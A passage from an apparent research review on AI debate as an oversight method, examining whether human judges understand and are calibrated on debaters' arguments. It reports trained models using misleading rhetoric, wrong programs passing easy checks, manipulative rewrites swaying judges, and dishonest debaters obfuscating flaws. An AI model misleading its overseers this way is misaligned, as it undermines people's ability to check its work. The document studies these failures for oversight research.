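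*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported similar evidence from another setup, where training from human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test set about shopping advice, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These results show that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but they don't show what readers understood.

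### When people can check the explanation

Explanations sometimes help people catch an AI system's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They define overreliance as agreeing with the AI when it is wrong. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer when checking is not worthwhile.

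With easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. With harder mazes, people who received explanations relied less on wrong answers than people who received only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. Explanations may help with hard mazes because people can check a proposed route in seconds by following it with a finger to see whether it crosses a wall, while finding a route themselves may take several minutes.

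Smaller studies also found that people did well with AI-written material. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust. AI-written explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, so the added confidence had some basis. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 programmers rated how well they understood code they had written alone and code they had written with a language model. Twelve said they understood their own code better, three said they understood the AI-generated code better, and 18 rated the two equally. The ratings roughly matched how quickly they dealt with small deliberate changes to the code, so they had a fair idea of what they understood.

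These results differ from the more worrying ones mainly in what people could check. Explanations seem to help when checking them takes much less effort than solving the problem, and when wrong answers usually fail the check. Palod's participants could not check advanced physics, and Wen's evaluators had only three minutes to compare an argument with a story of about 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text). In both cases, people often had to go by how convincing the explanation sounded. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning from an AI increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant parts of the text, which gives readers something they can inspect, had no notable effect on it.

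An easy check can still miss errors. In Wen's programming task, evaluators could run a simple test in seconds, but the trained model's wrong programs often passed it. A check that works on an ordinary explanation may fail on one from a model that was rewarded in training for passing that kind of check.

The maze studies also leave open how explanations affect the sense of understanding, since someone may accept a wrong route because checking it is too much trouble, while knowing that they have not understood the maze. The most useful explanations for a debate judge would make a bad step easy to test, not just easy to read. For example, a judge can check a quotation against its source, but can test a fluent paragraph of chemistry only if they know enough chemistry to tell when it is wrong.

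## What debate experiments show about judges' confidence and comprehension

The main debate experiments with human judges, by Michael and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), asked judges how sure they were of their verdicts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the paper by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, covers disputed claims about COVID-19. None of the four teams reports comparing judges' self-rated understanding with their tested understanding, so these experiments cannot show directly whether judges overestimate how much they have followed. A researcher could make that comparison by asking judges after a debate how well they understood each argument, then asking them what-if questions about it. Someone may have done so in less prominent work.

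The checks in these experiments were very easy. Carro and colleagues asked an attention question about an uncontroversial part of the subject and excluded people who got it wrong. Liu and colleagues, whose debates were about detective stories, asked what had happened in the story. For one story, the right answer was "A valuable necklace went missing," so a judge could pass without understanding any inference about who took it. Only two of 400 people failed this check, and the researchers excluded them along with 29 others who had read too fast.

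### Judges who follow and judges who guess

Confidence in a verdict is a poor substitute for a test of the arguments, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 100 people judge debates. Sixty of them follow the arguments and are right 85% of the time. The other forty lose the thread and guess between the two answers, so they are right half the time. Overall accuracy is then 71%:

0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% = 71%

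Their verdict calibration depends on how confident each group says it is:

| Confidence that judges report | Average confidence | Excess confidence, judges who followed | Excess confidence, judges who guessed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports 85% | 85% | 0 points | 35 points | 0.226 |
| Everyone reports 71% | 71% | −14 points | 21 points | 0.206 |
| Followers report 85%, guessers 50% | 71% | 0 points | 0 points | 0.177 |

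If everyone reports 85% confidence, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 14 percentage points. The sixty judges who followed the arguments are right 85% of the time, so they add nothing to this gap. The forty who guessed are right only 50% of the time, so each is overconfident by 35 points, and 40% of 35 is 14. Most of the judges are therefore well calibrated and a minority are badly overconfident, but a researcher who had only the verdicts and confidence ratings would conclude that judges in general are somewhat overconfident.

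If a warning to be more cautious led all the judges to report 71% confidence, the expected calibration error would fall to zero, but the guessers would still be 21 points overconfident and the others would become 14 points underconfident. Debate needs the pattern in the last row, where the guessers are no more accurate but know they are guessing.

The figures in the first row could also arise if no judge guessed. All 100 judges might follow every argument, but the evidence they see might point to the right answer in only 71% of debates. If they all reported 85% confidence, they would again be 14 points overconfident. These judges would need to learn how often a convincing case is wrong, while judges who guess without realising it would need to find out what they missed.

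### Debates about hidden stories

Judges in the earlier experiments were fairly well calibrated in their verdicts. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time, and their final verdicts had an expected calibration error of 0.11, or 11 percentage points. In consultancies with a human expert, judges were right 74% of the time and the calibration error was 0.17. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the calibration error was 0.16 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy.

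In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they gave probabilities between 90% and 100%. Below 90%, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, and judges of human consultancies tended to be overconfident. Hearing an opposing debater seems to have made judges more careful, except when they were already nearly certain.

The conditions favoured good calibration. Most judges had at least a year's experience of competitive debating. Judges learned the right answer after each debate, competed on a leaderboard that penalised misplaced confidence, and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. People supervising an AI system on questions nobody can check would not get this feedback.

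Akbir Khan and colleagues reported similarly high accuracy in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters were language models that could read a text hidden from the judges, and human judges were right up to 88% of the time. However, the researchers had chosen the judges partly for how well they explained their verdicts. Such people are probably better than average at following arguments, so we can infer little from the result about how often an ordinary judge fails to follow them.

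### Hearing one side and hearing both

Two later experiments measured judges' confidence before and after they heard the arguments. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and people with sceptical views, such as the belief that masks and vaccines are ineffective. GPT-4o argued over three rounds about whether a specific claim was true, and the judges could ask it questions. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions, and most judges took part in several.

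In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 92 people each read one debate about an unfamiliar scientific or technical claim and then gave a verdict on the claim. Another 80 each took part in one consultancy.

| Condition | Accuracy before → after | Brier score before → after | Average confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 0.272 → 0.231 | – |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 0.266 → 0.335 | – |
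| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | – | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | – | 57.4 → 73.4 |

Before the debates, Rahman and colleagues' judges scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50% (lower is better), and afterwards they scored slightly better. Much of the improvement came from being right more often: 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2%. If they had always reported confidence equal to their accuracy, they would have scored 0.233 before the debates and 0.210 afterwards. Their actual scores were 0.039 worse than this before and 0.021 worse afterwards, so their confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. But even after a debate, they would have scored better by reporting 70% confidence every time.

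Consultancy had the opposite effect. Accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the judges' score and the score for constant confidence grew from 0.029 to 0.095. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence in the wrong answer rose by 20.0 points in consultancy and 9.9 in debate.

These Brier scores treat the ratings as probabilities, which should be at least 50 for the answer a judge prefers out of two. But some judges began with a confidence of 40 or less in the answer they had just chosen, so they may have been reporting how strongly they felt. The same problem affects debate and consultancy, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score alone.

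However, the debate judges were a better-than-average selection of the consultancy judges and had already practised. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, with 68 people, and then invited 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy before the arguments was similar in the two conditions, so the debate judges did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may well have been better at following arguments about it.

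Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people for each condition, and found a similar contrast. Consultancy raised average confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy, while debate raised confidence by 10 points and accuracy by 16. Some of the consultancy judges' extra confidence may have come from questioning the expert themselves, since debate judges only read a transcript. Even so, two experiments on different subjects suggest that hearing a single expert makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

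In Carro and colleagues' study, debate produced a statistically significant gain in judges' accuracy, but only 57.6% of the 92 judges ended with the right answer. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the other 38 switched to the wrong one. Judges who had guessed again would have changed their minds more often and would have been about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. The final accuracy on its own, however, could be due to chance, because 57.6% is close to half for a group of this size.

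An accuracy of 57.6% can't show how many of the judges followed the debate. If those who followed it were right 85% of the time and the rest guessed, about 22% followed it. If those who followed it were right only 65% of the time, about 51% did. Judges who don't follow the debate may also do worse than chance if the wrong answer sounds better.

Another of Carro and colleagues' conditions comes closer to testing understanding. Eighty-nine people read a debate about one claim, then judged a related one. For example, the debate might be about whether the United States restricted existing supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the new question whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which could also be due to chance. Even a high score would have been hard to interpret, because someone who had learned only that supersonic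 airliners existed could answer the new question without following the arguments.

In another condition, judges discussed the debate in small groups after giving their own verdicts. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, but their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Discussing a debate may make people feel that they understand it better.

### What the most confident verdicts are worth

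If judges know when they have followed a debate, developers could train AI systems only on verdicts that judges feel sure about. Carro and colleagues tested this by pooling the judgments of judges who had only read a debate with those of judges from the group discussions. Overall, 61.3% of the judgments were right. Among those with a confidence of 85 or more, 75.0% were right, but these made up only 27.6% of the total.

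More confident verdicts were therefore more often correct, although a quarter of the most confident ones were wrong. Because the confidence ratings are not probabilities, these judges were not necessarily 10 points overconfident.

Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, only slightly more often than the 84% for all verdicts. Some of this shortfall may have come from the questions. A few were ambiguous or had doubtful official answers, and the researchers estimated that this limited accuracy to about 92.5%. A judge who understood every argument could still be overconfident if they ignored the chance that a question was flawed.

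In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, while judges overall were right slightly more than half the time. This may be partly because, for each story, the researchers had one debater accuse the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had suspected most. A judge could understand everything, be persuaded by a good argument against this suspect, and end up confident but wrong. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued about documented facts, which may have given the side with the right answer more material for its arguments.

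People who report high confidence can therefore be right 75% of the time, 88% of the time or less than half the time, depending on the people, the questions and the confidence scale. A developer couldn't safely reuse a cut-off that worked in one experiment in another.

### When presentation changes the verdict

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a debater can win votes through presentation. Two models argued about who had committed a crime, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

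- using many more words than necessary;
- using legal or technical jargon;
- using logical fallacies, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came first;
- building the later speeches around the facts that the debater had stated at the start, to exploit people's tendency to stick with early information.

After the researchers removed people who failed the checks, 369 remained. Each had read one debate, and 297 had read a rewritten version. Rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers rewrote the side accusing the culprit in some debates and the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, so the shift did not depend on which side was right.

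The fallacies are the most relevant to comprehension, because a judge who followed each inference should have put less trust in the side that used them. Verdicts instead moved towards that side by 7.1 points, but the confidence interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so the fallacies may have made no difference. None of the four effects was statistically significant alone. The largest, 11.1 points, came from the wordier speeches, which also contained an extra reason for the accusation, so judges who preferred them may have been responding to that reason instead of the length.

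The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it had moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on a model, and an arbitrary rhetorical flourish would probably have a smaller effect. However, training debaters to win could similarly select for tricks that work.

After giving their verdicts, participants said how noticeable any biased arguing had been and which side had done more of it. Of the 297 who had read a rewritten debate, 164 (55%) reported some bias, and 88 (30%) correctly named the more biased side. The 30% probably overstates how many could tell, because about 82 of the 164 would have been right if each had picked a side at random. People also reported some bias in 49% of the original debates, so they were only slightly better than chance at detecting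 the rewriting.

The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulative side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they identified the side after voting, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have rejected it. They were also about as accurate as the others at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). Either side can use manipulative tactics, so a judge can't determine which side is right just by spotting them.

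Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where the accuser spoke first may just have been easier.

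About two thirds of the judges also wrote a short explanation of their verdict, and these explanations are the best evidence of what they took from the debates. In the story about the necklace, the important clue was heel marks in the carpet. The debater accusing the innocent suspect, a colonel, pointed to his baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with four of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those who were wrong reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets.

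These people may have missed the argument about the heel marks, or understood it and found the pockets more convincing. A sentence or two about why someone chose a suspect isn't enough to tell which. Relying on physical evidence did not always help. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on it were right 12 times out of 19, while the others were right 31 times out of 41.

### Weaker models as judges

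Carro and colleagues also repeated their experiment with models in place of people, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from the debates and some chance of being misled. A human judge who had never heard of a technology had more to gain. Prior knowledge also makes model judges' accuracy hard to interpret, because a model can give the right verdict by recalling the answer and ignoring the debate.

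The researchers told some models to adopt a false view of the general topic so that they would start from mistaken beliefs, as many people did. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, while its average confidence fell from 94.3 to 87.8, which was still very high for a model that was wrong about four times in five. Under the same kind of instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers told the models both to answer from their assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments.

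Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, judging with no assigned identity, was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about as often as people. When they gave it the background and beliefs of one of their human participants and shared these details with the debaters, accuracy rose to 78.5%. The two experiments show that the effect of debate on a model judge depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Researchers could ask models what-if questions about each argument far more cheaply than they could ask people, but neither team reports doing so.

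### Flaws that even the honest debater cannot find

In some debates, even a judge who understood every word would be unable to tell who was right. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem they called obfuscated arguments, which they had found in debates between people about counterintuitive physics questions. As Michael and colleagues recount, a dishonest debater could give a long argument with many parts that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake.

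Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false. Bob knows the answer is wrong because he has solved the problem in another way. But he thinks each of Alice's steps is 99% likely to be right. If he has to choose one step for the judge to examine, he has about a 1% chance of picking the false one. The judge will probably find the step sound and side with Alice.

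Alice can hide a flaw in a long argument with much less work than Bob would need to find it. This threatens the central assumption of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge can't solve the problem by believing Bob whenever he says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that was correct.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into steps. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each step is to be true and no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice then picks a step and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If Bob gives all 100 steps a probability of 99% and mistakes in them are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is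 only about 37%:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Bob can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without knowing where it fails. To beat him, Alice has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which she can't reliably do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The proposal limits the arguments that honest provers can rely on. If the right estimate for each step were 99.9%, the chance that all 100 steps hold would be about 90%, so an error of less than one percentage point per step can make a strong argument look weak. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change much when the estimates are slightly off. A long proof that fails if any one step fails is not stable in this sense. The guarantee is also a theoretical result about debaters with similar computing power, and does not show that people can judge such debates well.

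Obfuscated arguments are a different problem from a judge's failure to follow a clear argument. A judge might understand each of Alice's 100 steps and answer every what-if question about them correctly, but still not know which step is false, because nobody in the debate knows. The judge's best response is then to report a probability near 50%, and reading more carefully would not help much. When a judge fails to follow a clear argument, the honest debater has found the flaw and explained it in terms the judge could understand, but the judge misses it. Asking the judge about the flaw before the verdict could reveal this.

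In Michael and colleagues' assessment, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of mistaken verdicts. Only 4% involved a debate that even an attentive judge would have found hard to follow. These percentages fit a total of 24 mistakes, with nine missed arguments and one confusing debate. The researchers did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but it may be harder to obfuscate in debates about stories, where debaters can quote the text, than in debates about physics.

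The researchers labelled these mistakes afterwards, knowing the right answer, and an argument can seem clearer in hindsight than it did to the judge. They also analysed only the mistaken verdicts, so they would not have counted any judges who missed an equally clear argument but still chose the right answer.

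## What explaining changes and what it leaves alone

Having to explain an argument might make judges rate their understanding lower, make them less confident in their verdicts, or help them reach better verdicts. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose judges are 80% confident in their verdicts and right 80% of the time. If explaining the arguments lowers their confidence to 65% but doesn't change their verdicts, they will still be right 80% of the time, but they will be underconfident by 15 percentage points.

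Much of the evidence comes from experiments on political opinions. Researchers can measure how strongly people hold an opinion before and after they explain something, but usually can't say whether the opinion is right.

### Explaining a policy and giving reasons for it

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 people in the United States how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants then explained step by step how two of the policies work. Their average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

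The researchers also measured how extreme people's opinions were. Participants rated each policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and extremity was the distance from the midpoint:

extremity = |rating − 4|

Someone strongly for or against a policy therefore scored 3, and someone neutral scored 0. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. They might have toned down their second answers because a strong opinion looks foolish after a poor explanation. To check this, the researchers had the other 111 people give their opinions only after explaining. Their average was 1.19, also significantly lower than 1.41.

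The analysis of a second experiment covered 47 people asked to explain how policies work and 65 asked to list reasons for their own positions. Opinions became more moderate after explaining but did not change after listing reasons. Self-rated understanding fell in both groups. It fell less in the group asked for reasons, and mainly among people who couldn't think of any. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that reasons can draw on values or hearsay, so people can list them without noticing how little they know.

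The difference between the two groups' opinions is barely large enough to take seriously. The paper reports it as statistically significant, but the published test statistic, F(1, 110) = 3.90, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.051.

In a third experiment, 92 people either explained a policy or listed reasons, then received a 20-cent bonus. They could keep it, turn it down, or give it to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people who started with the most extreme opinions, those who explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who listed reasons.

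### Lower ratings, unchanged opinions

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications with larger samples. Two repeated the comparison between explaining and listing reasons, with 306 and 405 people, and the third repeated the donation experiment with 343. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their opinions did not become more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio also checked whether the effects they found were too small for the original experiments to have had much chance of detecting them, and only one of the main effects passed this check.

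Other studies have also failed to find that explaining a policy moderates opinions. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after a period of political conflict. Positions were more extreme when people articulated their understanding of a policy. Yılmaz (2021), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, ran two replications with 241 and 250 people. Explaining a policy did not lower self-rated understanding or extremity any more than listing reasons did. That result casts some doubt on the idea that mechanistic explanations are especially good at exposing ignorance about policies.

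Summaries of the literature disagree about whether the finding that explaining moderates opinions has been replicated. The philosopher Neil Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, writes that several teams have replicated it. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only the studies by Crawford and Ruscio and by Walker's team, and classes both as failures. One of the papers Levy cites, *I Know That I Know Nothing* by Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, mainly tested a different idea, that making people less sure they understood policies would weaken the link between disagreeing with a group and being prejudiced against it. The first experiment, with 296 people, did not support this.

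*Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* reports a more favourable result. People whose self-rated understanding of COVID-19 fell further after an explanation task also tended to moderate their opinions more. But this does not show that the lower ratings caused the moderation, because some people may have moved all their answers towards the middle of the scale the second time.

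The larger replications deserve more weight than the original experiments. They suggest that explaining a policy often makes people say they understand it less without changing their opinion of it.

### Consequences and protected values

Steven Sloman, one of the researchers behind the 2013 experiments, proposed with Marc-Lluís Vives in 2022 that explaining a policy moderates people's opinions only if those opinions depend on what the policy would achieve. Other opinions rest on protected values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. Someone who opposes abortion on principle, for example, would probably still support a ban after learning that it increased the number of abortions.

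Sloman and Vives tested two policies that they expected people to judge by consequences, cancelling student debt and capping the price of prescription medicines, and two that they expected to involve protected values, stricter background checks for gun buyers and tougher conditions for US citizenship. Explaining the policies moderated opinions only on debt and medicines. It is less clear whether self-rated understanding followed the same pattern, because Sloman and Vives summarise it as falling only for those two policies, but Levy says it fell for all four.

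Sloman and Vives use this distinction to explain why Crawford and Ruscio found no moderation with the original policies. Eight years had passed, and opinions that once depended on consequences may have become a matter of party loyalty. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the replications had failed. Yılmaz also separated moral from non-moral policies and did not find the predicted effect for the non-moral ones, although a non-moral policy can still become a matter of party loyalty. A stronger test would be to ask people what their opinion of a policy is based on before they explain the policy, then check whether their answers predict who changes their mind.

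If Sloman and Vives are right, explaining should affect most debate judges more than it affects voters, because few people have a protected value at stake in whether a functor is unique. It might have less effect on judges of claims about masks and vaccines, like those in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

### Doubt and deference

People who realise how little they know might start listening to those who know more. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) tested this in five studies in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*. Participants rated their agreement with an economic claim from 1 to 5, such as that trade with China makes most Americans better off. After seeing how 100 people had answered, they rated the claim again. The researchers showed all participants the same answers, but told some that they came from economists and others that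 they came from members of the public.

In the first study, people wrote nothing beforehand. Their ratings moved somewhat further towards the economists' answers than towards the public's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In later studies, participants did a writing task first, and the table shows how far their average rating then moved towards the answers they saw.

| Study and task beforehand | Shift towards economists | Shift towards the public |
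|---|---|---|
| 1: none (trade with China) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 1: none (gold standard) | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 2: explain the economic issue | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3: explain the economic issue | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 3: explain recycling | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 4: explain the economic issue | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 4: explain how a helicopter flies | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 4: give reasons for their opinion | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 5: explain the economic issue | 0.32 | 0.15 |
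| 5: copy out a passage | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the second, third and fourth studies, people moved significantly further towards the economists than towards the public. It made no clear difference whether they had explained the economic issue or something unrelated, which fits the finding in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that doubt spreads beyond the thing explained. Giving reasons had about the same effect as explaining. But the two groups wrote much the same things, since explaining why you support a trade policy easily turns into explaining how trade works.

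Only the fifth study compared explaining with a writing task that should not make people feel ignorant. People who had copied out a passage also moved further towards the economists, and explaining did not significantly increase the difference. When Meyers and colleagues pooled all five studies, explaining seemed to make people favour the economists. However, the pooled analysis partly compares people from different studies. It also counts 2,862 participants although the studies recruited only 2,657, probably because it includes people from the first study twice, once for each issue they rated. The evidence that explaining makes people more receptive to experts is therefore weak.

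Even if the effect is real, it might not help a debate judge. The participants knew which answers came from economists, and on the trade question all 100 economists agreed. A debate judge hears two apparent experts disagree and isn't told which one is honest. A judge who feels ignorant might side with whoever sounds more expert, and a confident debater could encourage this by using technical language or treating a doubtful step as common knowledge. In a consultancy, the judge can defer to only one expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. None of these studies tested whether explaining makes people defer to a confident speaker who is wrong.

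The judge could respond more safely to feeling ignorant, for example by asking for another round or reporting a probability near 50%. But losing confidence can also be a mistake. Levy argues that people who discover they can't explain how vaccines work should usually stay just as confident in vaccination. The testimony of people who do understand vaccines justified their belief, which never depended much on their own understanding, so they lose knowledge if they abandon it. Levy suggests that public debates may cause the same loss, because audience members realise the details are beyond them and become agnostic even when experts agree.

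One could reply that these people have too little humility, since they assume that their own understanding is what counts. Levy considers this but blames a wider assumption that responsible people should work things out for themselves.

Whether failing to explain an argument should make a judge less confident depends on why they were confident. If Alice's argument merely seemed to make sense, failing to explain it is a good reason for doubt. But a judge who is confident because they checked a quotation and found that Bob had invented it can remain confident without understanding the rest. The judge in the dispute about functors did not need to know what a functor is. If someone asked them to explain it and they failed, they might conclude that they were not qualified to judge the dispute, and could abandon a correct verdict.

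### When explaining makes people surer

Some people rate their understanding higher after explaining, which averages hide. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, had about 50 students explain five devices. For zippers, 65% lowered their ratings and 16% raised them. For flush toilets, 39% lowered them and 31% raised them. Some of the increases were probably accidental, but others may have come from students who found they could explain a toilet better than they had expected.

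Older research suggests that explaining a claim can make people believe it more. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained how it could have led to a particular event later in the patient's life. They then considered that event more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Derek Koehler, who later worked on the study about economists, reviewed such research in 1991 and concluded that explaining why something might be true tends to make people more confident that it is. In his account, people have to assume a claim is true to explain it, and that assumption then affects how they interpret the evidence.

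People can also talk themselves further into opinions they already hold, which psychologists call self-persuasion. In work he reviewed in 1978, Abraham Tesser found that just thinking about something for a while can make people's attitudes towards it more extreme. Crawford and Ruscio found that people held their beliefs more strongly after justifying them. In the 2013 experiments, opinions did not become more extreme overall when people listed reasons, but they did among those who gave an evaluation of the policy as their reason, such as that it was unfair.

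These results are compatible with the illusion of explanatory depth if people's confidence depends on how easily an explanation comes to them. Someone explaining a lock has to say what happens inside it and will probably get stuck, which lowers their confidence. Someone explaining why a patient might later have run for office needs only a plausible story, and because almost any case history will supply one, their confidence rises. This would also explain why people who could think of no reasons for their opinion lowered their self-rated understanding. I know of no single experiment that establishes this account, but researchers could test it by having people explain the same claim under instructions that make the task easier or harder.

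The same difference could matter to a judge. A judge who explains why Alice's answer might be right is doing much the same thing as Ross's participants, and could end up more convinced without having checked anything. Judges are more likely to get stuck at a bad step if they explain how each of her steps supports the next. Explaining the alternative also helps. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people were less biased towards an outcome they had explained if they also explained a different one.

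### Justifying an answer

Explaining can also improve people's answers. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) reviews experiments in which people had to justify their decisions. In several, justification reduced framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how the same option is described, for example whether a medical programme is described by the lives it saves or by the deaths that still occur. In others, it lowered overconfidence or led people to think in more complex ways.

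In an earlier experiment by Isler and colleagues, people who wrote at least a sentence explaining their reasoning did better on a test of trick questions. One question of this type asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. The answer is second, but many people first think of first place. Writing down their reasoning gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

This evidence is more relevant to verdicts than the research on political opinions, because the questions have right answers. But trick questions contain everything needed to answer them, and most people can find the answer on a second look. So having to justify a verdict might help a judge who has overlooked a contradiction in the transcript. It is less likely to help a judge who doesn't know enough chemistry to recognise a false premise. That judge may just write a fluent defence of the wrong verdict.

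Justification also takes time. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, people who explained every answer spent a median of 389 seconds on the test, compared with 93 seconds for people who only answered the questions. A developer could use that time to collect more verdicts instead, so justification would have to improve verdicts enough to make up for the smaller number.

### How long the lowered ratings last

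If one failed explanation made people permanently more realistic, judges might need to explain only occasionally. The best evidence on this comes from the students who returned to Wilson's laboratory an average of eight days after their first session. Their ratings of the devices they had explained had risen slightly since the end of that session, but were still clearly below where they had started. The rise was significant in the statistical model that fitted the data better (p = 0.010) but not in a simpler one (p = 0.067).

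The students' doubts extended beyond the devices they had explained. Wilson also asked them about devices that were not in the first session, such as a humidifier and a vacuum cleaner. The table shows their ratings for the devices they explained in the second session.

| What students had done with the device a week earlier | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Rated and explained it | 3.13 | 2.93 |
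| Only rated it | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Nothing | 2.91 | 2.82 |

The opening ratings for the three sets did not differ significantly. Wilson suggests that the students had carried their doubts over to the new devices, and that these ratings were already so low that explaining could hardly lower them further. But no one rated the new devices without having gone through the first session, so the new devices may simply have been harder to understand. The students also knew they would have to explain the devices, which may have made their ratings cautious even if they had learned nothing about the limits of their knowledge.

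Wilson did not test how well the students understood the devices, so the lasting drop could have made their ratings more accurate or merely lower. The difference matters for judges who work through many debates, because a judge who fails to explain one argument might remain cautious for a week, even in debates they follow perfectly well. It is also unclear whether this caution would affect their verdicts, since Wilson measured only self-rated understanding, and Fernbach and colleagues measured people's opinions just after they had explained the policies.

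## Having judges restate the arguments before deciding

Wilson's experiment did not show whether explaining had made the students' self-ratings more accurate. This would be easier to check in a debate, because the transcript contains the argument the judge is supposed to have understood. Before deciding, the judge could restate each side's steps in their own words, and someone could compare the restatement with what the debaters wrote.

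The procedure might go like this:

1. The judge reads the whole debate.
2. The judge rates from 1 to 7 how well they understand each of the main steps on both sides.
3. The judge restates both arguments, explaining how each step supports the next.
4. A scorer marks the restatement against a list of the steps.
5. The judge rates their understanding of each step again, without seeing the score.
6. The judge gives a verdict and the probability that it is right.

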